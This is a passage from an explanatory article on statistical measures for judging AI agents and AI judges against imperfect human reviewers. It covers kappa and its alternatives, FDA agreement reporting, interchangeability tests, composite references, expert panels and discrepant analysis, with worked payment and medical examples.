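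Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that kappa misjudges chance agreement when a trait is very rare or very common. In Gwet's view, two raters agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and competent raters guess on only some cases. Gwet's alternative coefficient, AC1, estimates how much guessing there was from how evenly the ratings are spread. If p is the average of the two raters' flagging rates, the estimated share of cases involving a guess is 4p(1 − p). A guess leads to agreement half the time, so

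P_e = 2p(1 − p),

and AC1 puts this figure into the same formula as kappa. For the perfect agent and the reviewer, p is 1.89% and chance agreement is only 3.7%, compared with 96.28% under kappa. AC1 is 0.98. For the agent that approves everything, it is 0.97.

The derivation assumes that a rater who isn't guessing is always right, and that each rater's sensitivity equals their specificity. Neither assumption holds for the reviewers described so far. A reviewer who misreads a rule is wrong without guessing, and the payments reviewer is much better at recognising good payments than bad ones. An agent that approves everything isn't guessing either, but it misclassifies every bad payment. Its decisions contain no information about which payments are bad, so its kappa is 0.

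Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend another coefficient, the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. Its numerator is the square of the number of cases where both judges say yes, plus the square of the number where both say no. Its denominator is the product of the two judges' yes totals, plus the product of their no totals. They prefer it partly because it stays close to raw agreement when nearly all cases fall into one category. In the payments example this is a disadvantage, because B barely separates the perfect agent (0.98) from the agent that approves everything (0.97).

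### Whether the low kappa is a mistake

Whether kappa needs repairing depends on what the comparison is for. Gwet gives the example of two raters who agreed on 118 of 125 participants. Scott's pi, which is closely related to kappa, was −0.03, and Gwet regards this as paradoxical because one would expect such raters to be reliable. AC1 for the same data is 0.94. But all 118 agreements were on the common category, and for each of the other seven participants, only one rater chose the rare category. A researcher who wants to know whether the raters usually classify people the same way might reasonably prefer AC1, but pi would be more useful if the rare category contained the dangerous cases.

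One of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples of the first paradox has the same pattern. Two raters agree on 90 cases in the common category and on none in the rare one, with five disagreements in each direction. Kappa is −0.05, while AC1 and B are both about 0.89. Abou Mrad and colleagues use the same numbers to show how high agreement can hide failures. In their example, an AI judge and a group of clinicians check 100 AI-written medical notes for a missing emergency instruction, and the AI judge misses all five unsafe notes.

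Their other example compares two AI judges, each of which agrees with the clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. Judge A misses all five unsafe notes but raises no false alarms, while Judge B catches all five but raises five false alarms. Kappa is 0 for Judge A and 0.64 for Judge B, which ranks them correctly if missing an unsafe note is worse than raising a false alarm. PABAK is 0.90 for both, and AC1 is slightly higher for Judge A (0.947) than for Judge B (0.942).

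The review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against comparing AC1 values with kappa values or applying Landis and Koch's labels to AC1. When almost every case is negative, AC1 will be close to 1 for almost any pair of judges who rarely flag anything. An organisation that switched from kappa to AC1 but kept a threshold of 0.8 would therefore make the test much easier to pass.

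### Separate agreement on positive and negative cases

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own answer to the paradoxes was to stop using a single number. They proposed reporting agreement on positive decisions and on negative decisions separately:

positive agreement = 2 × both flag / (2 × both flag + disagreements),

with the corresponding formula for negatives. Positive agreement is the same calculation as the F1 score, with the reviewer's decisions in place of the truth. For the perfect agent, it is 160/378, or 42%, and negative agreement is 99%. For the agent that approves everything, the figures are 0% and 99%.

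The perfect agent's positive agreement (0.42) is almost the same as its kappa (0.41), because kappa approaches positive agreement as the cases that both judges pass make up more of the sample. When those cases dominate, a low kappa alongside high raw agreement means that the judges seldom flag the same cases, which an organisation looking for rare failures needs to know.

These formulas treat the two judges alike, as kappa does, so they do not show which of them flagged more. Regulators of medical tests use a different pair of figures. *Positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement* are the apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity described earlier, under names that make no claim about accuracy:

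| | Perfect agent | Approves everything | Copy of the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positive agreement | 42% | 0% | 100% |
| Negative agreement | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Positive percent agreement | 29% | 0% | 100% |
| Negative percent agreement | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The separate figures for positives make the useless agent easy to spot. But the agent that copies the human judge still gets a perfect score on every line, as it would on any measure that uses only the two judges' decisions and gives its top score to complete agreement.

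### When FDA calls a result agreement instead of accuracy

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that a test's developer report sensitivity and specificity if the developer compared the test with a reference standard. If using the standard on every patient is impractical, the developer can use it on some and adjust the estimates. If no reference standard exists, a panel of experts may be able to construct one, ideally before anyone collects a specimen and always independently of the new test's results.

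If none of this is possible, the developer should report positive and negative percent agreement and should not call them sensitivity and specificity. The FDA also asks for the full two-by-two table, confidence intervals and a description of the comparison method. It discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone.

One of its examples shows why it recommends both figures. Tests A and B each agree with the comparison method on 552 of 572 people, or 96.5%. Test A flags 40 of the method's 59 positives, a positive percent agreement of 67.8%. Test B flags 40 of 41, or 97.6%. Kappa is 0.78 for both tests because it doesn't depend on whether the 19 extra positives came from the comparison method, as with Test A, or from the new test, as with Test B.

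Agreement also depends on the direction of the comparison. The perfect payments agent holds 29% of the payments the reviewer holds, but the reviewer holds 80% of the payments the agent holds. Someone could call either number the agreement on held payments, so FDA recommends stating the exact calculation.

Percent agreement has some of the same weaknesses as kappa. In another FDA example, the number of healthy people in a study quadruples while the error patterns of a new test and a comparison method stay the same. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, but positive percent agreement falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. With more healthy people, the comparison method gives more false alarms, and the new test does not repeat most of them. A company therefore can't assume that positive percent agreement measured in one department will hold in another with a different share of bad payments.

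FDA also warns against leaving out unclear results. As one option, it suggests calculating the figures twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. The same approach could work for an agent that sometimes answers "not sure", unless the organisation has already decided to send such cases to a person. Leaving out the "not sure" answers could remove many of the hardest cases from the comparison.

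The 2007 guidance is still FDA's final version. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, its medical device centre's agenda for the year that ended in September 2026, lists no replacement. The guidance is not legally binding, and it covers diagnostic tests with two possible results, not AI agents in general. Abou Mrad and colleagues apply the same distinction to AI judges of clinical text. They ask for sensitivity and specificity when clinicians' settled labels serve as a reference standard, and for percent agreement when clinicians' ratings are only a comparison. They also ask researchers to report which answer counts as positive and how common it was.

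By this rule, an online marketplace could call its AI's 95.8% match with a senior reviewer "accuracy" only if the reviewer's decision counted as a reference standard. For FDA, what counts as a reference standard depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. Few fields where companies use agents have an equivalent body of opinion, so a company would usually have to justify its own choice of reference standard.

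If the reviewer in the payments example does not qualify, the company would report the perfect agent's positive percent agreement as 80/278, or 29% (95% confidence interval: 24% to 34%). The wording would be correct, but many readers would still take it to mean that the agent misses most bad payments. To find out that the agent was right about all 198 payments that only the reviewer held, the company would need to check them against another source of truth.

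## Is it enough to disagree with humans no more than they disagree with each other?

A company with no better source of truth than its reviewers can still measure how often two reviewers disagree about the same case. It can then use that rate, instead of a fixed target, as the limit on how often the agent may disagree with a reviewer. If the agent stays within that limit, the company could replace a reviewer with the agent without making its decisions less consistent.

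Suppose two reviewers each get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong, with 20 mistakes in common. They disagree on 120 cases, or 12%. A perfect agent disagrees with each reviewer on only 8%, so it passes this comparison even though it failed the fixed target of 5% earlier. The human baseline also adjusts for the task. An agent's disagreement rate of 9% is poor if reviewers differ on 2% of cases and good if they differ on 20%.

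*How to show that a new imaging method can replace a standard* (Omoumi and Obuchowski, 2021) describes a study in which radiologists read spinal MRI scans made with a standard protocol and with a shorter one. For some findings, kappa between the two protocols was only 0.39, but the researchers did not report how well each radiologist agreed with their own earlier readings. If the radiologists were just as inconsistent when rereading the standard scans, the low kappa is no reason to reject the shorter protocol.

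A model can agree with humans more than humans agree with each other, especially when the human annotators are noisy. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed this with simulations, though people often assume it is impossible. For example, the perfect agent above agrees with each reviewer on 92% of cases, while the reviewers agree with each other on 88%.

### Interchangeable medical tests

Medical statisticians use this comparison to decide whether a new test can stand in for an old one. Barnhart and Haber modelled their version on FDA guidelines for deciding whether two drugs are equivalent for individual patients. Obuchowski, Subhas and Schoenhagen (2014), in *Testing for Interchangeability of Imaging Tests*, use an *individual equivalence index*. For results that fall into categories, it is

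γ = (how often two readings with the old test agree) − (how often the new test agrees with the old one).

Before collecting data, researchers choose the largest γ they would accept. They call the tests interchangeable only if the upper end of the confidence interval for γ is below that limit.

In one of their examples, doctors use CT images to choose the size of a replacement heart valve. An expert measured the images of 109 patients twice by hand and twice with a semi-automated method. The two manual measurements led to the same valve size for 103 patients, or 94.5%. Pairing each manual measurement with each semi-automated one gives 436 comparisons, of which 382 agreed, or 87.6%. The index is therefore 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 12.2. Using the two methods interchangeably would more than double the expert's rate of disagreement with himself, from 5.5% to 12.4%. The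 new method would fail with a limit of 5 points and pass with a limit of 15. Choosing the right limit requires a clinical judgement about wrongly sized valves.

For numerical measurements, γ compares average squared differences instead. It then works out as

γ = (average difference between the tests)² + variance of the new test − variance of the old test.

A new test that is more consistent than the old one can therefore be somewhat biased and still pass. *Automated bone age assessment in a German pediatric cohort* (Gräfe, Beeskow and colleagues, 2023) applied the index to software that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. The index was −14.3 (interval −27.6 to −1.1), so the software differed from the three experts less than they differed from each other. For boys, the software's estimates differed from the experts' by 3.4 months on average, and the index was −6.9. The paper calls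 the software interchangeable for boys too, but that interval extends to 12.7, so the software could differ from the experts more than they differ from each other.

The index needs repeated, independent readings by people like those the new test would replace. Omoumi and Obuchowski add two conditions that a single number may not reflect. The new test must produce disagreements similar in type as well as number, and it must supply all the information that doctors relied on the old test for.

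### The Discrepancy Ratio

*Discrepancy Ratio* (Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues, 2020) divides the model's average discrepancy from the human annotators by the annotators' average discrepancy from each other. The agent in the earlier example, which was wrong on 50 of 1,000 cases, disagreed with its reviewer on 9% of cases, while reviewers disagreed with each other on 12%, so its ratio is 9/12, or 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the annotators than they are to one another. In a small sample this can happen by luck, so the ratio needs a confidence interval.

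*Discrepancy Ratio* reports that its models outperformed even the best human experts on two medical imaging tasks. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses a similar ratio based on kappa, where a value above 1 means the model "performs better than the average annotator". In both papers, better performance means closer agreement with the annotators, not necessarily greater accuracy.

### The alternative annotator test

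Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the comparison to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, case by case, whether the model or that annotator agrees with more of the others, then repeats this for each annotator. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

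Suppose that in 100 cases the model does better than the first annotator on 10, worse on 12 and equally well on 78. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good on 88 cases and the annotator on 90. Because the model is cheaper, the test gives it an allowance, ε. With ε at 0.15, the model has to beat 75 instead of 90, and its lead over 75 is statistically significant in a t-test (p is about 0.003). The model therefore "wins" against an annotator who did slightly better. It passes the whole test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

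Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, because experts cost more. A model compared with experts therefore gets the largest allowance, even though experts often do the work where mistakes matter most.

The test assumes that the annotators' collective answer approximates the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with categories, the best possible model under their measure always gives the majority answer. As with kappa, an agent that copied the majority's mistakes would get a perfect score.

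### What passing implies about accuracy

The earlier formula for disagreement shows when passing does imply accuracy. Let b_AH be the share of cases that the agent and a reviewer both get wrong, and b_HH the share that two reviewers both get wrong. The agent disagrees with a reviewer on e_A + e_H − 2b_AH of the cases, and two reviewers disagree on 2e_H − 2b_HH. The agent's rate is no higher than theirs exactly when

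e_A ≤ e_H + 2(b_AH − b_HH).

If the agent shares as many mistakes with a reviewer as another reviewer does, passing means that it is at least as accurate as they are. If it shares more, for instance because it learned from human labels, it can pass while being less accurate. The next table uses the two reviewers above, who are each wrong on 80 of 1,000 cases and disagree on 12%:

| Agent's mistakes | Shared with each reviewer | Disagreement with each reviewer | Result |
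|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8% | passes |
| 50 | 20 | 9% | passes |
| 150 | 60 | 11% | passes |
| 60 | 0 | 14% | fails |

The third agent passes even though it makes nearly twice as many mistakes as a reviewer. The fourth makes fewer mistakes than a reviewer but fails because its mistakes are different from theirs. Even a perfect agent can fail if the reviewers make many of the same mistakes. If they shared 60 of their 80 mistakes, they would disagree with each other on only 4% of cases, while the perfect agent would disagree with each of them on 8%. A perfect agent passes only if the reviewers share no more than half of their mistakes.

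Some evidence suggests that models that pass the test also tend to be accurate. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the alternative annotator test to data in which different people label different cases. Omar and colleagues tried 18 language models on 20 datasets, and only 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset passed, even with each model's best prompt. One dataset, of labelled photographs, also had reliable answers, against which the average human was 94% accurate. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the humans, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is a good result, but humans find the task easy. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators.

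### A noisy panel lowers the bar

An agent is held to a lower standard when reviewers often disagree with each other. Omar and colleagues' test replaces one of three human answers on each case with the model's answer, then measures agreement within the panel using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for several judges. If the humans agree at level R, the test allows agreement to fall by up to 0.1(1 − R), or 10% of the humans' disagreement.

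Two of the three pairs in the mixed panel include the model. If it agrees with the humans at level a, agreement in the mixed panel is roughly (R + 2a)/3, and in a large sample the model passes if a is above R − 0.15(1 − R):

| Agreement between humans | Agreement the model needs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | below 0 |

In the bottom row, a model that guesses at random could pass. Omar and colleagues found the same thing in simulations, where random models started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. They recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. By this calculation, though, a model could pass at 0.2 while agreeing with humans only slightly more than chance would predict.

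With few cases, noise can also make a model less likely to pass. Calderon and colleagues point out that inconsistent annotators make it harder to establish whether the model or a human agrees with them better, so a good model may fail for lack of evidence. But they warn that someone could deliberately choose weak annotators to make a model look good, and they ask researchers to always report how well the humans agreed.

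For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two people and five AI models judged 90 items, deciding for example whether later astronomy papers had answered a research question, partly addressed it or ignored it. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.17. The models' kappas with one of them, a professional annotator, ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so all five met the human baseline. But Mao concluded that the categories had failed, because two careful people could not apply them consistently.

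The frontier models in Mao's study agreed with one another at 0.60. Checking the AI judges only against each other would have overstated their reliability about threefold. The models may have interpreted the categories more consistently than the people did, or they may have made the same mistakes as each other.

Low human agreement also makes it hard to tell good judges from bad ones. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, analyse the usual practice of scoring everyone against the majority opinion of a group of experts. If each expert independently sides with the majority 60% of the time, another expert from the same profession can expect to score 60%, and has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80 out of 100. The expert's expected score is only ten points higher than that of someone flipping a coin. If experts side with the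 majority 90% of the time, the gap is forty points.

Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern in 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the majority label, and three others and the AI models were scored on how well they matched it. In spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 when the first five were unanimous, more than 22 points above the leading models. When the five split three to two, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models about 0.76. For an enlarged heart, the overall scores were nearly equal, at 0.68 for the radiologists and 0.66 for Google's Gemini 3, but the gap was 0.35 on the unanimous cases.

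They recommend reporting results separately by level of expert agreement, especially when overall performance is below 80%. An organisation could do the same by having several reviewers decide each case in its sample. If the agent matches the reviewers only on cases where they disagreed with each other, that is weak evidence of skill.

### Essay scoring

Exam boards have used human-human baselines for much longer than AI developers have. In 1999, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL, began using a program called e-rater to score essays. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012), Williamson, Xi and Breyer of ETS set out the conditions such a program should meet. Its agreement with human raters, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily, should be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between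 two humans. Its average score should also be close to the human average, overall and for each group of test-takers.

If two human raters agree at 0.85, the program needs 0.75, but if they agree at only 0.60, it still needs 0.70. Unlike a purely relative test, the fixed minimum keeps the required agreement from falling below 0.70 when the human raters are unreliable. Programs that met the conditions could take over part of the work of a second human rater. On the TOEFL, ETS combined e-rater's score with a human's, and on the GRE it used e-rater as a check that could lead to another person scoring the essay.

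Critics showed that a program could reach this level of agreement without judging what makes writing good. Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, argued in 2014 that the systems in a well-known trial had relied far too heavily on essay length. In timed exams, stronger writers tend to write more, so a program that rewards length will often agree with human raters who are judging the argument. Perelman and his students then built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into long, grammatical nonsense, and commercial scoring systems gave its essays high marks. ETS researchers had found a similar weakness in 2001, when they invited experts to fool e-rater. One expert repeated the same few paragraphs dozens of times and received the top score.

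Besides agreement, Williamson and colleagues wanted evidence that the features a program measures are related to writing quality, and that its scores are related to other measures of ability. Keeping a human rater also limits the damage, because a person would notice a nonsense essay. But a sample of ordinary essays could not have exposed the problem, since hardly any were written to get a high score from a machine. An agent that approves invoices because they are neatly formatted could likewise agree with its reviewers until fraudsters learn to format invoices neatly.

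### Does an agent only need to match the person it replaces?

Defenders of these tests reply that nobody requires a new employee to be infallible. If a company already trusts a single reviewer's decisions, an agent that does the job equally well leaves it no worse off and probably saves money. Calderon and colleagues make this argument about noisy annotators. Their test is meant to decide whether a model is a reasonable alternative to hiring another person, so they argue that a model more reliable than weak annotators should pass. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it holds only if the agent's mistakes do no more harm than the reviewer's.

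An agent can match the human baseline while making worse kinds of mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, the reviewer missed 20 of 100 bad ones and wrongly held 60 of 900 good ones. Two such reviewers with conditionally independent errors would disagree on 14.4% of invoices. An agent that paid every invoice would disagree with each of them on 14.0%, so it would pass a test based on disagreement rates. A test based on kappa would reject this agent, because its kappa with each reviewer is 0, while the reviewers' kappa with each other is 0.40. But an agent that held 55 of the bad invoices and none of the good ones would also have a kappa of 0.40 with each reviewer. It makes fewer mistakes than a reviewer, 45 against 80, but it pays more than twice as many bad invoices.

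Calderon and colleagues found something similar in real data. Human raters gave summaries the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. The model Mistral also gave high marks to nearly everything, and it passed the test on that question. Models that gave the top mark about 30% of the time scored much lower. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the rarer answers in such cases.

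An agent's mistakes may also fall more heavily on some people. In a dataset on chatbot safety, Omar and colleagues found four models that passed when compared with all the raters together. When they repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

The defenders' reply also fails when every copy of an agent makes the same mistake. Suppose a company has 100 offices, each with its own reviewer, and each reviewer has a 5% chance of misreading a new rule. About five offices will get it wrong, and their decisions will stand out from those of the other 95. If one agent with the same 5% chance of error serves every office, there is a 95% chance that all the offices get the rule right and a 5% chance that they all get it wrong. The expected number of affected offices is five either way. But if the agent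 misreads the rule, no office's decisions will stand out from the others, and the company may have to reverse twenty times as many decisions.

People can also exploit a mistake that never varies. A student who learns that one examiner overrates long essays gains little, because students can't choose who marks their work. If the same program marks every essay and overrates long ones, any student who learns this can get a higher mark by writing more.

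## Does a panel or a second opinion repair the human reference?

A company that doubts its reviewer can ask for another opinion, as Utah's prescription pilot does with a second-physician review. It can combine the opinions by a fixed rule, have a panel vote on or discuss each case, or seek the extra opinion only when the agent and the first reviewer disagree. Any of these will change the measured disagreement, sometimes moving it further from the agent's true error rate.

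### Combining reviewers by a fixed rule

A *composite reference standard* is a fixed rule that turns several imperfect judgements into one. With two reviewers, the company could treat a payment as bad if either holds it (the "any" rule) or only if both do (the "all" rule). The next table applies such rules to the earlier 10,000 payments, of which 100 are bad. Each reviewer catches 80% of the bad payments and passes 98% of the good ones, and their errors are conditionally independent.

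| The reference holds a payment if | Bad payments caught | Good payments held | Holds that are right | Perfect agent disagrees | Agent that pays everything disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the only reviewer holds it | 80 | 198 | 29% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| either of two does | 96 | 392 | 20% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| both of two do | 64 | 4 | 94% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| any of three does | 99 | 582 | 15% | 5.8% | 6.8% |
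| all three do | 51 | 0 | over 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| at least two of three do | 90 | 12 | 88% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

With two reviewers, the "any" rule raises sensitivity from 80% to 96%, because a bad payment gets through only if both reviewers miss it (20% × 20% = 4%). But a false alarm from either reviewer is enough to hold a good payment, so the number of good payments held almost doubles. Only about 20% of held payments are bad. A perfect agent's disagreement rate rises from 2.2% to 4.0%, so adding the second reviewer makes the agent look worse.

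Under the "all" rule, 94% of the holds are right and the perfect agent disagrees on only 0.4% of payments. But the reference misses 36 of the 100 bad payments and counts an agent as wrong for catching them. With three reviewers who must all agree, the reference misses 49. The perfect agent disagrees with it on 49 payments and the agent that pays everything disagrees on 51, so the comparison barely distinguishes them. A majority of three does best here, but it needs three reviewers on every case and depends heavily on their errors being independent.

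Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues (2013), in *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, argue for composite reference standards, which combine several tests by a fixed rule. A fixed rule is transparent and easy to reproduce, and it treats every patient the same way. If several tests together identify a disease better than any one of them, scoring a new test against the combination will be less biased. They warn that the choice of rule matters and recommend fixing it before the study begins.

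One of their examples shows how much the rule for combining two tests can matter. The example is based on a study of a rapid test for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection, and uses laboratory culture and microscopy as the reference for 100 patients. If a positive result on either counts as an infection, the rapid test has a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 98%. If both must be positive, the same results give a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 80%. The rapid test disagrees with the reference on 6 patients under the first rule and 16 under the second. A company that chose its rule after seeing the results could pick whichever made its agent look better.

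A composite helps only if its members catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 bad payments, and 15 of these are the same for both because neither can open the supplier database. Under the "any" rule, the reviewers would then catch about 85 bad payments together instead of 96, and would still raise the extra false alarms. Naaktgeboren and colleagues suggest choosing tests that measure different biological aspects of a disease. For payments, one reviewer could read the invoice while another phones the supplier.

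In *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) used tests for chlamydia to study the "any" rule, which counts a case as positive if any component test is positive. They derived the rule's accuracy algebraically and found that it is guaranteed to improve on a single imperfect test only if no component ever gives a false positive and the composite's errors are conditionally independent of the new test's. Human reviewers seldom avoid false positives entirely. If the agent has learned the reviewers' mistakes, its errors are not independent of theirs, and it can look better against the composite than it is.

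Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, showed that adding tests can make a composite less accurate, as happens in the table when a third reviewer is added under the "any" rule. Four of the six people who wrote the 2013 article also co-wrote this critique. Dendukuri and colleagues also found that results based on a composite vary with prevalence. In the payments example, the perfect agent's apparent sensitivity under the two-reviewer "any" rule is 20% when 1% of payments are bad, but would be 86% if 20% were bad.

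Their underlying objection is that a composite discards information. The "any" rule treats a payment that both reviewers held the same as one that only one of them held, although in the table 64 of the 68 payments that both held are bad, compared with 32 of the 420 that only one held. Dendukuri and colleagues instead recommend latent class models, which estimate the reviewers' error rates jointly. A simpler improvement is to report the agent's results separately for each combination of reviewers' decisions, as Naaktgeboren and colleagues also advise.

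### Panels that vote or discuss

A panel of experts can weigh each piece of evidence in context, which a fixed rule cannot do. But its decisions are harder to reproduce and depend on how the panel works. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used such panels. Three-quarters of the panels had three members or fewer. Panels decided by group discussion in 51 studies and by a majority of individual opinions in 17, but the review found no good evidence about which method works better.

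*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and Shetty, 2021) compared the two methods directly. Six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, such as fractures and an enlarged heart. They first read each image alone, then discussed their differences online in two separate panels of three. The researchers measured how often individual readers agreed with each other and how often the two panels did.

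Majority votes agreed with each other more often than individual readers did for all six findings. Discussion improved agreement further for an enlarged heart, fractures and collapsed lungs, mainly by reducing missed findings. This makes sense for a finding like a fracture, which one reader may overlook but recognise once a colleague points it out. In a vote, the only reader who noticed it would lose two to one. Duggan and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the finding, and for some they favour the most sensitive reading, which resembles the "any" rule.

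Their measure was reproducibility, though, and two panels can reproduce the same mistake. Voting removes errors that affect one reader at a time, but it reinforces errors that most readers make. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 100 were misleading. The agent and the reviewer each got 70 of those wrong, along with 18 of the other 900. The next table replaces the single reviewer with a panel of similar reviewers who vote, again assuming that errors are independent within each group of cases:

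| Reference | Misleading cases wrong | Other cases wrong | Disagreement with the agent | Agent's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70 | 18 | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| Majority of three | 78 | 1 | 5.8% | 8.8% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100 | 0 | 4.8% | 8.8% |

The panel of three makes fewer mistakes in total than one reviewer, 79 instead of 88, but almost all of the 79 are on misleading cases, where the agent usually makes the same mistake. The disagreement rate therefore falls further below the agent's true error rate. A very large panel would be wrong about every misleading case, since most of its members would be. More votes can't help if most voters lack the fact that settles the case. A discussion could help if one member knows that fact and the others listen.

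A discussion can also spread a mistake. The 2013 review notes that panel members influence one another, for better or worse. It suggests that members first record their own judgements and then discuss only the difficult cases, which also saves time. The company should keep the original votes so that it can tell whether the members agreed from the start or one persuasive member changed the others' minds.

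Seeing the agent's answer can also bias a panel. Only 31% of the studies in the review withheld the result of the test under evaluation from the panel. Showing the result risks the incorporation bias described earlier, but withholding it can make the panel's diagnosis worse if the result contains useful information. To address this, two studies asked the panel for a diagnosis before and after revealing the result, as Baltay and colleagues did with their students.

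Readers often can't tell which of these precautions a study took. In the review, 83% of the studies left out at least one important detail, such as who was on the panel, what the members saw or how they reached a decision. Readers learn little about how good a reference is if they are told only that it came from "expert consensus".

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Convening a panel for every case is expensive, so a company may send it only the cases on which the agent and the reviewer disagree. This seems efficient, because when the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. They run a third test on the patients for whom the new test and the reference differ, use the result to correct the reference, and recalculate the new test's accuracy.

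FDA's 2007 guidance works through an example with 220 people. The columns on the right show the truth for everyone:

| New test | Comparison method | People | Have the condition | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

A researcher who rechecks only the disagreements learns the truth about the nine people in the middle rows. The new test was right about eight of them, and the comparison method was right about one. The researcher then corrects the comparison method's eight mistakes and assumes that the other 211 results are right:

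| | Original comparison | After rechecking disagreements | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement or accuracy | 95.9% | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

The corrected figures still count seven mistakes that both methods made as correct results, including six people whose condition both missed. The original comparison overstated the new test's sensitivity by about 5 percentage points, and the correction increased the overstatement to more than 11.

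Overall agreement can only rise or stay the same under this procedure, because nobody rechecks the agreements. A disagreement becomes an agreement if the third test matches the new test, and stays a disagreement if it matches the comparison method. FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the result. In this example, it would turn four or five of the nine disagreements into agreements, raising overall agreement to about 98%.

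The same thing happens with an agent. In the earlier sample of 1,000 cases, only the agent was wrong on 30, only the reviewer on 60 and both on 20. If a perfect auditor rechecks the 90 disagreements, the company will find the 30 errors that only the agent made and may report an error rate of 3%. The true rate is 5%, because the agent also made the 20 shared errors, which the auditor never rechecked. In general, this method measures e_A − b, the agent's error rate minus the shared error rate, which is a minimum for the agent's error rate.

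### What the rechecked cases can show

Rechecking disagreements shows whether the agent or the reviewer makes more mistakes. Mistakes they share add equally to both totals, so they don't affect the difference. In this sample, the agent makes 30 fewer mistakes than the reviewer. But the rechecked cases don't show whether the agent made 30 mistakes and the reviewer 60, or the agent 200 and the reviewer 230. The FDA accepts that this method can show which of two tests is right more often, but not the relative size of the difference.

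If the company also knows the reviewer's error rate, it can work out the agent's. Suppose cases with known answers show that the reviewer gets 80 of 1,000 wrong. The agent makes 30 fewer mistakes, so it gets 50 wrong, which is the correct number. Unlike the earlier correction, this calculation doesn't assume independent errors, but it requires an auditor who is right about the disagreements and known-answer cases that are about as hard for the reviewer as ordinary ones. If the reviewer's true error rate is 10% instead of 8%, the estimate for the agent will be two points too low.

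The auditor also has to be more reliable than the two parties. The FDA says that if the third test isn't a reference standard, its results provide little or no usable information about the new test's performance. Repeating the new test or the comparison method doesn't help either. If a second reviewer repeats the first one's mistake, the recheck will wrongly count the disagreement as the agent's error.

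### The dispute over discrepant analysis

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the 1990s, when laboratories were adopting DNA-based tests for chlamydia. These tests could detect infections that were missed by the older method of growing the bacteria in culture. In *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, Hadgu (1996) criticised the use of discrepant analysis to estimate the new tests' accuracy, and a later paper by Hadgu called the method "biased" and "unscientific" in its title. One basic objection is that the new test helps decide which patients get a third test, so it helps define the standard researchers use to judge it.

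Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that leaving the old reference uncorrected also causes bias, and that discrepant analysis may be the less biased option. If culture misses an infection that the new test finds, an ordinary comparison counts the correct result as a false positive. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* (Green, Black and Johnson, 1998) examined this situation, in which the new test may be more sensitive than its reference.

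Whether it is depends on how many mistakes the two tests share. In the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, the agent's sensitivity was 80% but appeared to be 48%. If a perfect auditor rechecks the disagreements, the figure becomes 84%, which is much closer to the truth. That example assumed conditionally independent errors. Now suppose that the agent and the reviewer miss the same 20 bad invoices:

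| | Before rechecking | After rechecking | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 48% | 84% | 80% |
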